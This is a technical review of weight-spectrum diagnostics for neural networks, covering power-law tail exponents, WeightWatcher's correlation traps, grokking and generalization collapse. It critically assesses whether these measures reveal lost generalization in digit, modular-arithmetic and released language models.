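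The divergence below 2 also belongs to an idealized tail that never ends. In any real layer, the average of all the eigenvalues equals the average squared weight, which is always finite. (Martin and Hinrichs associate the boundary at 2 with infinite variance. For the eigenvalues themselves, the variance is already infinite at every exponent up to 3, and at 2 the mean becomes infinite too.)

### Difficulties with the fit

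A layer has only as many eigenvalues as its smaller dimension. Each hidden layer of Prakash and Martin's digit network has 200, only some of them in the tail, and the output layer has ten. For n independent values, the standard error of the fitted exponent is about (α − 1)/√n. If the true α is 2, the standard error is 0.14 for 50 eigenvalues and 0.32 for ten, so the fitted value could easily be 1.8. The formula is only a rough guide, because eigenvalues are not independent and it ignores uncertainty about where the tail starts.

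That uncertainty can be large. In one layer of VGG19, an image classifier, Martin and Hinrichs found two starting points with almost equally small Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances, one of which gave a bad fit. They say such near-ties are not uncommon. Starting too high leaves too short a tail and makes the exponent too large. They also suspect that some researchers who found no power law in network weights had not estimated the exponent and the starting point together. If so, the fitting procedure can affect whether a layer appears to have a power-law tail at all.

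The maximum-likelihood formula returns an exponent for any list of positive numbers above the chosen starting value, including lists that follow no power law. Martin and Hinrichs say that a power law with a cutoff sometimes fits better. They also report that in large modern networks, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the data and the fitted power law is often a better guide to a model's quality than the exponent. Noisy data or labels, they add, can make the exponent misleadingly small. The exponent is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how well the power law fits.

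Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* that the shape of a matrix also affects its spectrum. The eigenvalues of a random matrix lie closer together when the matrix is long and narrow. They extend down to zero in a square random matrix, but in a 512 × 100 one, the shape of the last layer of an image classifier the paper discusses, the largest is only about seven times the smallest. Training starts from this narrower spectrum, so a well-trained layer of that shape can have a large exponent and appear poorly trained.

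One way to correct for the shape of weight matrices is to cut each matrix into overlapping blocks with the same ratio of rows to columns, pool the eigenvalues of the blocks and fit one exponent to them. A test of this correction used the exponents in pruning, which removes weights from a trained model, to decide how many weights to remove from each layer. With 80% of the weights of the language model LLaMA-7B removed, correcting for shape reduced its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 96.0 to 79.4. The correction evidently makes comparisons between layers more useful. The pruning result does not test the threshold of 2, which came from fits to whole matrices and may not apply to blocks.

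Hu and colleagues also judge layers by their tails, but they fit the exponent to a fixed number of the largest eigenvalues instead of searching for the best starting point for the tail, because earlier work found this more reliable for guiding training. They also say that well-trained and overtrained layers both tend to have small exponents, so in their view a small exponent alone does not indicate overfitting.

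Matrix shape is less of a problem when the same layer is measured at different times, because the shape stays fixed. A fall in the exponent can then reflect a real change in the weights, even if the individual estimates are biased. Comparing the digit network's layers with each other is riskier, since the first is 784 × 200 and the second is square.

### Shuffling the weights

A heavy tail in a layer's weight spectrum can have two sources. Correlations among ordinary weights can concentrate the layer's strength in a few directions, or a few weights can be so large that they produce large eigenvalues wherever they are in the matrix. Heavy-tailed self-regularization is about the first source. Randomly shuffling the matrix's entries helps distinguish the two sources, because it destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their values.

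If the shuffled entries behave like independent random numbers without extreme values, the spectrum of a large matrix follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. With Q = N/M and s the standard deviation of the entries, the density of the eigenvalues is

ρ(λ) = Q / (2πs²) × √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)] / λ

between the two edges

λ₋ = s²(1 − 1/√Q)² and λ₊ = s²(1 + 1/√Q)²

and zero outside them. A square matrix has Q = 1 and edges at 0 and 4s². For the 784 × 200 layer Q is 3.92, which puts the edges at about 0.24s² and 2.27s².

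In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue varies slightly around the upper edge. These Tracy–Widom fluctuations shrink as the matrix grows, and for a 200 × 200 matrix they are typically about 0.1s². WeightWatcher fits the Marchenko–Pastur law to the shuffled spectrum, raises the upper edge by a margin to allow for the fluctuations, and counts every eigenvalue above the raised edge as a correlation trap.

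### What survives the shuffle

A single very large weight can produce a trap. Prakash and Martin prove a sufficient condition for this in an appendix to their February 2026 paper. If one entry has size a, its column has a squared length of at least a², so the largest eigenvalue is at least a²/N. In a 200 × 200 matrix, this lower bound exceeds the edge of 4s² if a is larger than 2s × √200, or about 28s.

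The condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores the other entries. Random matrix theory has a more exact result for a random matrix to which one adds a matrix of rank one, such as a single large entry or the same constant everywhere. If t is the largest singular value of the added matrix divided by s√N, then in the square case an eigenvalue separates from the others when t is greater than 1, and it lies at

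λ = s² × (t + 1/t)²

For one entry of size a in a 200 × 200 matrix, t is a/(s√200), so the threshold is 14s, half the value in the published condition.

Adding a small constant m to every entry can separate an eigenvalue from the rest. A 200 × 200 matrix filled with m has a singular value of 200m, so t is m√200/s and reaches the threshold when m is only 0.07s, or 7% of a standard deviation. Shuffling can't remove the shift, because it leaves the mean of the matrix unchanged.

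| Mean of all entries | Single entry with the same effect | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07s | 14s | 4.0s² (at the edge) |
| 0.10s | 20s | 4.5s² |
| 0.14s | 28s | 6.3s² |
| 0.20s | 40s | 10.1s² |

These values are calculated from the general formula, not taken from published measurements of trained layers. A simpler calculation supports them. For an input of length 1 with 200 equal components, the squared output divided by N averages s² + 200m². With a mean of 0.2s, this average is 9s², so the largest eigenvalue must be at least about 9s², which is consistent with the formula's 10.1s². An eigenvalue just past the threshold would lie within the Tracy–Widom fluctuations, so WeightWatcher would probably need a mean closer to 0.1s to count a trap.

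Prakash and Martin also quote a threshold for rank-one additions, but for a square matrix theirs is t = 2 instead of t = 1, which makes traps look harder to produce than they are. They seem to have confused the strength an addition needs with the position of the edge, which is at 2²s² = 4s².

A mean of 0.07s is too large to arise by chance. The average of 40,000 independent entries with a true mean of zero would typically be within 0.005s of zero, so 0.07s is 14 times the expected error. Something in training must have shifted the weights. Martin and Hinrichs note that training doesn't explicitly control the mean, so it may drift harmlessly, and they suggest that re-centring the weights could help.

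Shifting all of a layer's weights by the same amount produces only one trap, because a constant matrix has rank one. Several traps in the same layer therefore point to several extreme entries, or to a distribution of entries with very heavy tails.

### What a trap records

A "correlation trap" indicates that some of a layer's weights are extreme or that all of them are shifted. Despite its name, it cannot reveal correlations between weights, because the program shuffles the weights before calculating any eigenvalues, which destroys the correlations. Two layers with the same 40,000 values, one arranged by training and the other in random order, therefore have the same number of traps, apart from chance differences between shuffles.

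Prakash and Martin have described traps in two ways. In February 2026, they called the single-entry explanation "purely magnitude-driven" and independent of correlations. In May, they wrote that such outliers indicate "structured, non-random correlations associated with overfitting". The February description fits the measurement. Learned correlations may well be why certain weights became extreme during training, but establishing that requires examining the original matrix, as they did when they displayed the digit network's weights as images.

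A layer without traps can also have memorized its training data. If the memorized information lies in the arrangement of many ordinary weights, shuffling the weights erases it.

Traps and the tail exponent are not fully independent, because an extreme weight also affects the original spectrum. Adding a single eigenvalue of 100 to the earlier list of 1, 2, 4 and 8 lowers the fitted exponent from 1.96 to 1.57, with the tail still starting at 1. One outlier can therefore lower a layer's exponent below the supposed overfitting threshold even if the rest of the tail is unchanged. Martin acknowledges that traps can distort the fit this way, and adds that an exponent can also fall smoothly below 2 without a trap.

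The link between traps and generalization is less clear. Martin and Hinrichs induced traps by using smaller batches or a higher learning rate, and the affected networks performed worse. Both changes also make training noisier, which could harm accuracy and create extreme weights without one causing the other. Martin and Hinrichs say they do not fully understand where traps come from, and they do not claim that every trap goes with worse generalization.

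Two checks would identify the source of a trap. If subtracting the layer's mean from every weight removes the trap, the shift caused it. If the trap remains but capping the few largest weights removes it, those weights caused it. Running the modified network on test data would then show whether the shift or the extreme weights had affected its accuracy.

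## Whether weight spectra reveal lost generalization

A useful weight-based test must distinguish a collapsed network from one that still generalizes and from one that has not yet grokked. Prakash and Martin measured tail exponents and counted correlation traps at all three stages of their long runs. The exponent did not distinguish the collapsed network on modular addition. The trap count did in every run they have published, but those runs don't rule out that very long training alone causes the traps.

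### Tail exponents

In the digit network without weight decay, the exponent fell throughout training. In the modular addition transformer, it fell during grokking and rose again when test accuracy dropped.

| Average exponent | Before grokking | Peak test accuracy | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first hidden layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Digits, second hidden layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
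| Digits, both layers | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Modular addition, eight weight matrices | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |

The digit results only partly fit the theory. An exponent of 2 is supposed to mark an ideal layer, but the average exponent was still 2.9 at peak accuracy and dropped below 2 only while accuracy was falling. Prakash and Martin attribute the delay to the small training set and suggest that traps were already harming the network by the time the exponent reached 2. Even if they are right, an exponent of 2 did not identify the best version of this network.

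The exponent of 0.9 is also odd, because the usual maximum-likelihood formula always gives a value above 1. WeightWatcher, however, sets an upper limit for the tail, and a fit with such a limit can give an exponent below 1. A few extreme eigenvalues can also pull the exponent down, so the drop below 2 may reflect the same extreme weights that produce traps, in which case it isn't independent evidence.

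For modular addition, the threshold of 2 gives the wrong answer at both stages. At peak accuracy, four of the eight matrices had exponents between 1.56 and 1.92, which the theory interprets as overfitting. After accuracy fell, all eight were between 3.17 and 5.03, within the range for well-trained layers. Before grokking they had been between 2.81 and 5.22, so the exponents of the collapsed network look much like those of a network that has yet to generalize. (Prakash and Martin's text mentions exponents below 2 after the fall, but their table lists none.)

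Prakash and Martin point out that the whole spectrum of the transformer's embedding follows a power law, not just the tail, which makes the fits unreliable. They conclude that nearly all the layers were strongly overfitted at every stage and call the state at peak accuracy "rule-based memorization". But the network they saved at the peak had an accuracy of 1.0 on the unseen pairs. A simpler conclusion is that a heavy-tailed spectrum does not mean overfitting in this network.

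### Correlation traps

Trap counts separate the stages much better. WeightWatcher found no traps in either network before grokking or at peak accuracy. After the fall, the digit network had 7.5 ± 5.6 traps in its first hidden layer and 1 in its second. The modular addition transformer had between 3 and 7 in each of its eight matrices, with a mean of 4.88. In the eight-layer model that answered two-step questions, traps appeared at about the time the test loss reached its minimum. Repeating the shuffle changed the counts only slightly. (A table in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* lists one trap per layer in the digit network at peak accuracy, but the text beside it and both later papers give zero.)

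The extreme weights in the digit network are large enough to explain these traps. According to the random matrix formula for a single large entry, a first-layer weight produces an outlying eigenvalue once it is about 20 standard deviations from zero. If most weights kept their starting spread, that threshold is about 3.3 in magnitude. The two most extreme weights, −14.8 and +5.7, both exceed it. In the second layer the threshold is about 4.6, and the most extreme weight, −4.7, barely passes it. Prakash and Martin say that a trap usually comes from several large or moderately large weights together.

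The traps therefore show that training made some weights extreme. It is harder to establish that they indicate lost generalization, because the collapsed digit network had also trained by far the longest, for 10 million steps compared with about 100,000 for the network measured before grokking. If AdamW without weight decay gradually produces extreme weights in any network, a network that never generalized would also have traps after 10 million steps. Traps would then indicate long training without regularization rather than lost generalization, but no published run has tested this.

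The run with weight decay comes closest to a control in which generalization lasts through long training. Test accuracy stayed near its peak, but the network still ended with two traps in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The run that lost about half its accuracy also had exactly one trap in the second layer. Treating every trap as a warning would therefore have meant rejecting a network that had lost very little accuracy.

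Prakash and Martin suggest that the number of traps reflects how much generalization is lost. They base this on two runs, of which the one without weight decay had more traps and a larger drop in accuracy. The relationship doesn't hold across tasks, because the modular addition transformer averaged more traps per matrix than the digit network did per hidden layer (4.88 against 4.25) but kept more of its accuracy.

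They also describe a control meant to show that the number of traps does not depend simply on the size of the weights. In networks with rescaled weights, the average count was again zero at the first two stages and rose to 4.56 after the fall. If they had only rescaled saved networks, this result would have been guaranteed, because multiplying a layer's weights by c multiplies both its eigenvalues and the Marchenko–Pastur edge by c², which leaves the number of traps unchanged.

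The earlier turning points in these numbers suggest that they come from a separate training run. If so, they are a useful repetition. But they do not distinguish the effect of traps from that of weight size, because the weights grew at the same stage as the trap count.

### Three versions of the claim

In June 2025, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* said the exponent alone could separate all three stages, and used traps as supporting evidence. It covered only the digit network. By February 2026, Prakash and Martin had added modular addition, where the exponent moved in the opposite direction after the fall. They now treated traps as the primary signal and the exponent as a weaker, secondary one. In May 2026, they relied only on traps.

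They also changed their description of the timing. In 2025, they wrote that the exponent's drop below 2 "directly precedes and coincides with" the fall in accuracy, which would make it an early warning. In February 2026, they wrote that the exponent drops below 2 just after accuracy falls, although elsewhere in the same paper they still called the exponent an early warning.

Prakash and Martin reasonably replaced an indicator that failed, but the runs that led them to choose traps cannot also serve as an independent test of traps. The best candidate for such a test is the experiment on two-step questions, which they added after making traps their main signal. Traps appeared in that experiment as test accuracy declined, but the results are only plotted. The trap count also leaves out the layer that encodes word positions, because it is an embedding table and not an ordinary layer, although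 the modular addition count includes an embedding table, which had 7 of the 39 traps.

Prakash and Martin also narrowed the claim in May 2026, writing that they do not claim every form of overfitting produces traps. A network without traps may therefore still have lost generalization.

### Comparison with other indicators

Using only the digit network, Prakash and Martin compared their measures with the overall size of the weights and with three indicators that Satvik Golechha had proposed for grokking.

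- **Weight norm**, the overall size of the weights, kept rising in the run without weight decay, both while test accuracy improved and while it fell.
- **Activation sparsity** is the share of neuron outputs below a chosen threshold. It also rose through most of training, with a slight dip around peak accuracy. The dip appeared in the run with weight decay too, so it does not predict whether accuracy will collapse or level off.
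- **Absolute weight entropy** is the sum of −|w| × ln |w| over all weights w. Golechha had linked a sharp decrease to generalization, but it also decreased sharply during the collapse.
- **Local circuit complexity** measures how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights are set to zero. Low values are supposed to indicate a stable, general solution, but they stayed low during the collapse.

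Some of these indicators may respond to the same extreme weights as traps. A weight of 0.1 adds 0.23 to the entropy, while a weight of −14.8 subtracts about 40, so a few extreme weights can lower the entropy considerably. Entropy fails as an indicator of lost generalization because it can also decrease when a network begins to generalize.

*Grokking and Generalization Collapse* rejects activation sparsity partly because nobody knows which value should count as a warning, whereas the exponent has a fixed threshold of 2. But that threshold gave the wrong answer on modular addition, which undermines this argument.

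The comparison omits a simpler measure, the largest weight in a layer divided by the standard deviation of all the layer's weights. Prakash and Martin object that any threshold for large weights would be arbitrary and depend on the weights' scale. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that dependence, and random matrix theory gives a threshold of about 14 for a 200 × 200 layer. Traps have an advantage if they detect groups of moderately large weights that this ratio misses, but nobody has measured how often that matters.

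### Removing traps

If traps cause the loss of generalization, removing them should restore some of it. Prakash and Martin trace a trap in the shuffled matrix to a direction in the original weights and replace that direction with a random one. They then give the original and altered networks the same random inputs, which are tokens or, for the digit network, numbers with a preset mean and spread.

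They score the change in the outputs by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the probabilities that the two networks assign to the possible answers and m is the average of p and q, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ × Σ p × ln(p/m) + ½ × Σ q × ln(q/m)

The score for each input ranges from zero, when the two networks' probabilities are identical, to a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. For example, if one network assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two answers and the other assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.063. The final score is the average over all the random inputs.

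Within each network, removing traps with higher scores changed test accuracy more. The score can therefore identify important directions without real data, but it cannot distinguish helpful directions from harmful ones, because it is positive whichever way the outputs change.

Removing most traps either lowered test accuracy further, along with training accuracy, or had a very small effect that was sometimes positive. Prakash and Martin still call a trap "harmful" if removing it raises or lowers test accuracy, and "benign" if the effect is negligible. This definition counts a direction that the network needs for its correct answers as harmful, so "influential" would be a more accurate word.

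The best evidence of actual harm comes from the digit network, where replacing one trap direction reduced the late network's tendency to answer 5. But the paper presents this as a change in the pattern of errors and doesn't report how much test accuracy improved.

These results do not rule out that traps cause the loss. The rest of the network may have adapted to the extreme weights, so that removing them late does damage even if the network would have generalized better had they never formed. Prakash and Martin note that a removed trap may have carried correlations the network had learned. They also report that removed traps usually return when training continues, so removing them does not stop whatever produces them.

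A better test would be to repeat the digit run while preventing traps from forming, by capping each weight at, say, ten standard deviations of its layer's weights. If test accuracy still fell, extreme weights would not be necessary for anti-grokking. Weight decay reduced both the traps and the fall in test accuracy, but it also limits the growth of all other weights, so the run with weight decay doesn't isolate the effect of traps.

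Prakash and Martin offer a statistical reason why traps could matter. A prediction dominated by a few weights or a single direction can be more sensitive to chance features of the training sample than one that combines many comparable weights. Traps concentrated on a few weights might therefore do more harm, but they found that concentration only weakly predicted the effect of removing a trap, and that the relationship varied between experiments.

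### Released language models

Prakash and Martin also applied WeightWatcher to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two reasoning models whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. In February 2026 they reported an unusual number of layers with exponents below 2. In May they showed trap counts for each layer and called the number of traps large. They suggested that models of this size may be overfitting their training data in harmful ways.

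The exponents are weak evidence, because half the matrices in the modular addition transformer had exponents below 2 when it generalized best. The trap counts are hard to interpret without counts from comparable models and from earlier stages of training, and Prakash and Martin report neither. They also don't report removing traps from these models or testing the models for any loss of ability.

They acknowledge that the results are "screening evidence only" and do not establish harmful behaviour, and they warn against using trap counts as universal scores of quality or safety. Elsewhere in the same paper, they propose that regulators could use traps as an unbiased gauge of a model's safety, but the evidence better supports their warning.

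Screening also requires a low rate of false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 released models have lost generalization, and that a test detects all 50 but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag 145 models, and only about a third of them would have the problem. Nobody has measured the false alarm rate for correlation traps.

Some developers already use the exponent during training. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a Polish language model, describes running WeightWatcher on saved copies from one training phase to help choose between models and adjust training. This use did not test whether the exponent identified the better models.

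### Tests by other researchers

Charles Martin created WeightWatcher, co-wrote all three papers on anti-grokking and, with Hinrichs, first proposed correlation traps. Tests by other groups would therefore be especially valuable, but no other group has yet examined whether traps reveal lost generalization. The closest work by other groups tests the exponent, or related measures, on other questions.

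In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) asked whether WeightWatcher's measures predict how much a network reveals about its training data. They trained 44 networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and another 44 on Volkert, a dataset of numerical tables. They then ran an attack that tries to determine whether a given example was in the training set. Such attacks exploit memorization, but a network can memorize examples and still generalize.

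The exponent's rank correlation with the attack's overall success was −0.08 on the photographs and 0.61 on the tables. The correlations were more consistent, at −0.36 and −0.37, when the attacker was allowed very few false positives. These negative correlations mean that networks with smaller exponents tended to leak more, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests. A smaller exponent, at least down to 2, is supposed to mean better generalization, which should reduce leakage.

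Preen and Smith used the exponent to separate high-risk networks from the rest. It ranked a high-risk network above a safer one about 75% of the time on both datasets, where chance would be 50%. This is useful for a measure that needs no data, but it is still wrong in about a quarter of comparisons. They trained every network for 100 epochs using plain gradient descent with momentum, and did not test traps or the threshold of 2.

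Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, tested a different spectral measure, which they derive from Bayesian statistics and call the Bayes free energy. For a layer with m outputs it is

F = (λ/2m) × (sum of the eigenvalues) − (1/2m) × (sum of their logarithms) + ½ ln(2π/λ)

Here the eigenvalues are those of W-transpose times W, and λ is an adjustable constant. The first term penalizes large weights, and the second penalizes directions that the layer maps almost to zero. Co-author Michael Mahoney developed heavy-tailed self-regularization with Martin.

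They trained the image classifier ResNet50 for 200 epochs on each of two sets of photographs. It reached 99% training accuracy by about epoch 25. Over the whole run, the correlation between F and test cross-entropy was 0.93 for one set and 0.98 for the other. This is the strongest evidence that a spectral measure can track overfitting after a network has fitted its training data. But the evidence is about cross-entropy, which can get worse while accuracy barely changes.

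The measure also needed test data, because Wilson and colleagues set λ using the epoch with the lowest test error, which they acknowledge as a limitation. When they instead recalculated λ from the weights at every epoch, the correlation was poor. F then depends only on the shape of the spectrum, because multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change F. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from the size of the weights.

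The direction of change also differs. Their measure of heaviness fell during training, so the overfitted ResNet50 had lighter tails by this measure, whereas the digit network's tails became heavier. The two results are not directly comparable because the ResNet50 measure also depends on the size of the weights. Across published models, F correlated with test results in several families but not in vision transformers, where the older heavy-tail measures also failed.

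Changes in other weight indicators after grokking don't necessarily signal lost generalization. In Truong's addition networks, the embedding's effective rank fell sharply after grokking while test accuracy kept rising. A single checkpoint can also be misleading. Two groups of networks had effective ranks of 46 and 48 when they grokked, but ended at 42 and 12, respectively.

*A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) reports on an indicator that measures loops in the arrangement of a network's internal representations. In twelve runs on modular arithmetic, the indicator fell during grokking in ten and rose in two, so its direction was not reliable even for this better-studied transition. It also requires test examples and may depend on the scale of the representations.

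Most other detectors are designed to predict when grokking will start. *ILDR* (2026) proposes one that, according to Truong, compares distances between and within classes on held-out data. Another detector in Truong's survey comes with an analysis of the trade-off between false alarms and advance notice, but it is designed to distinguish runs that will grok from runs that won't.

There are too few published runs to estimate the false-alarm rate for correlation traps. Each of the three main experiments had a generalizing network with no traps or almost none. If these count as three independent cases with no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 63% (the 95% upper confidence bound). Showing that the rate is below 5% would take about 60 independent generalizing networks with no traps, some of them trained for as long as the collapsed ones.
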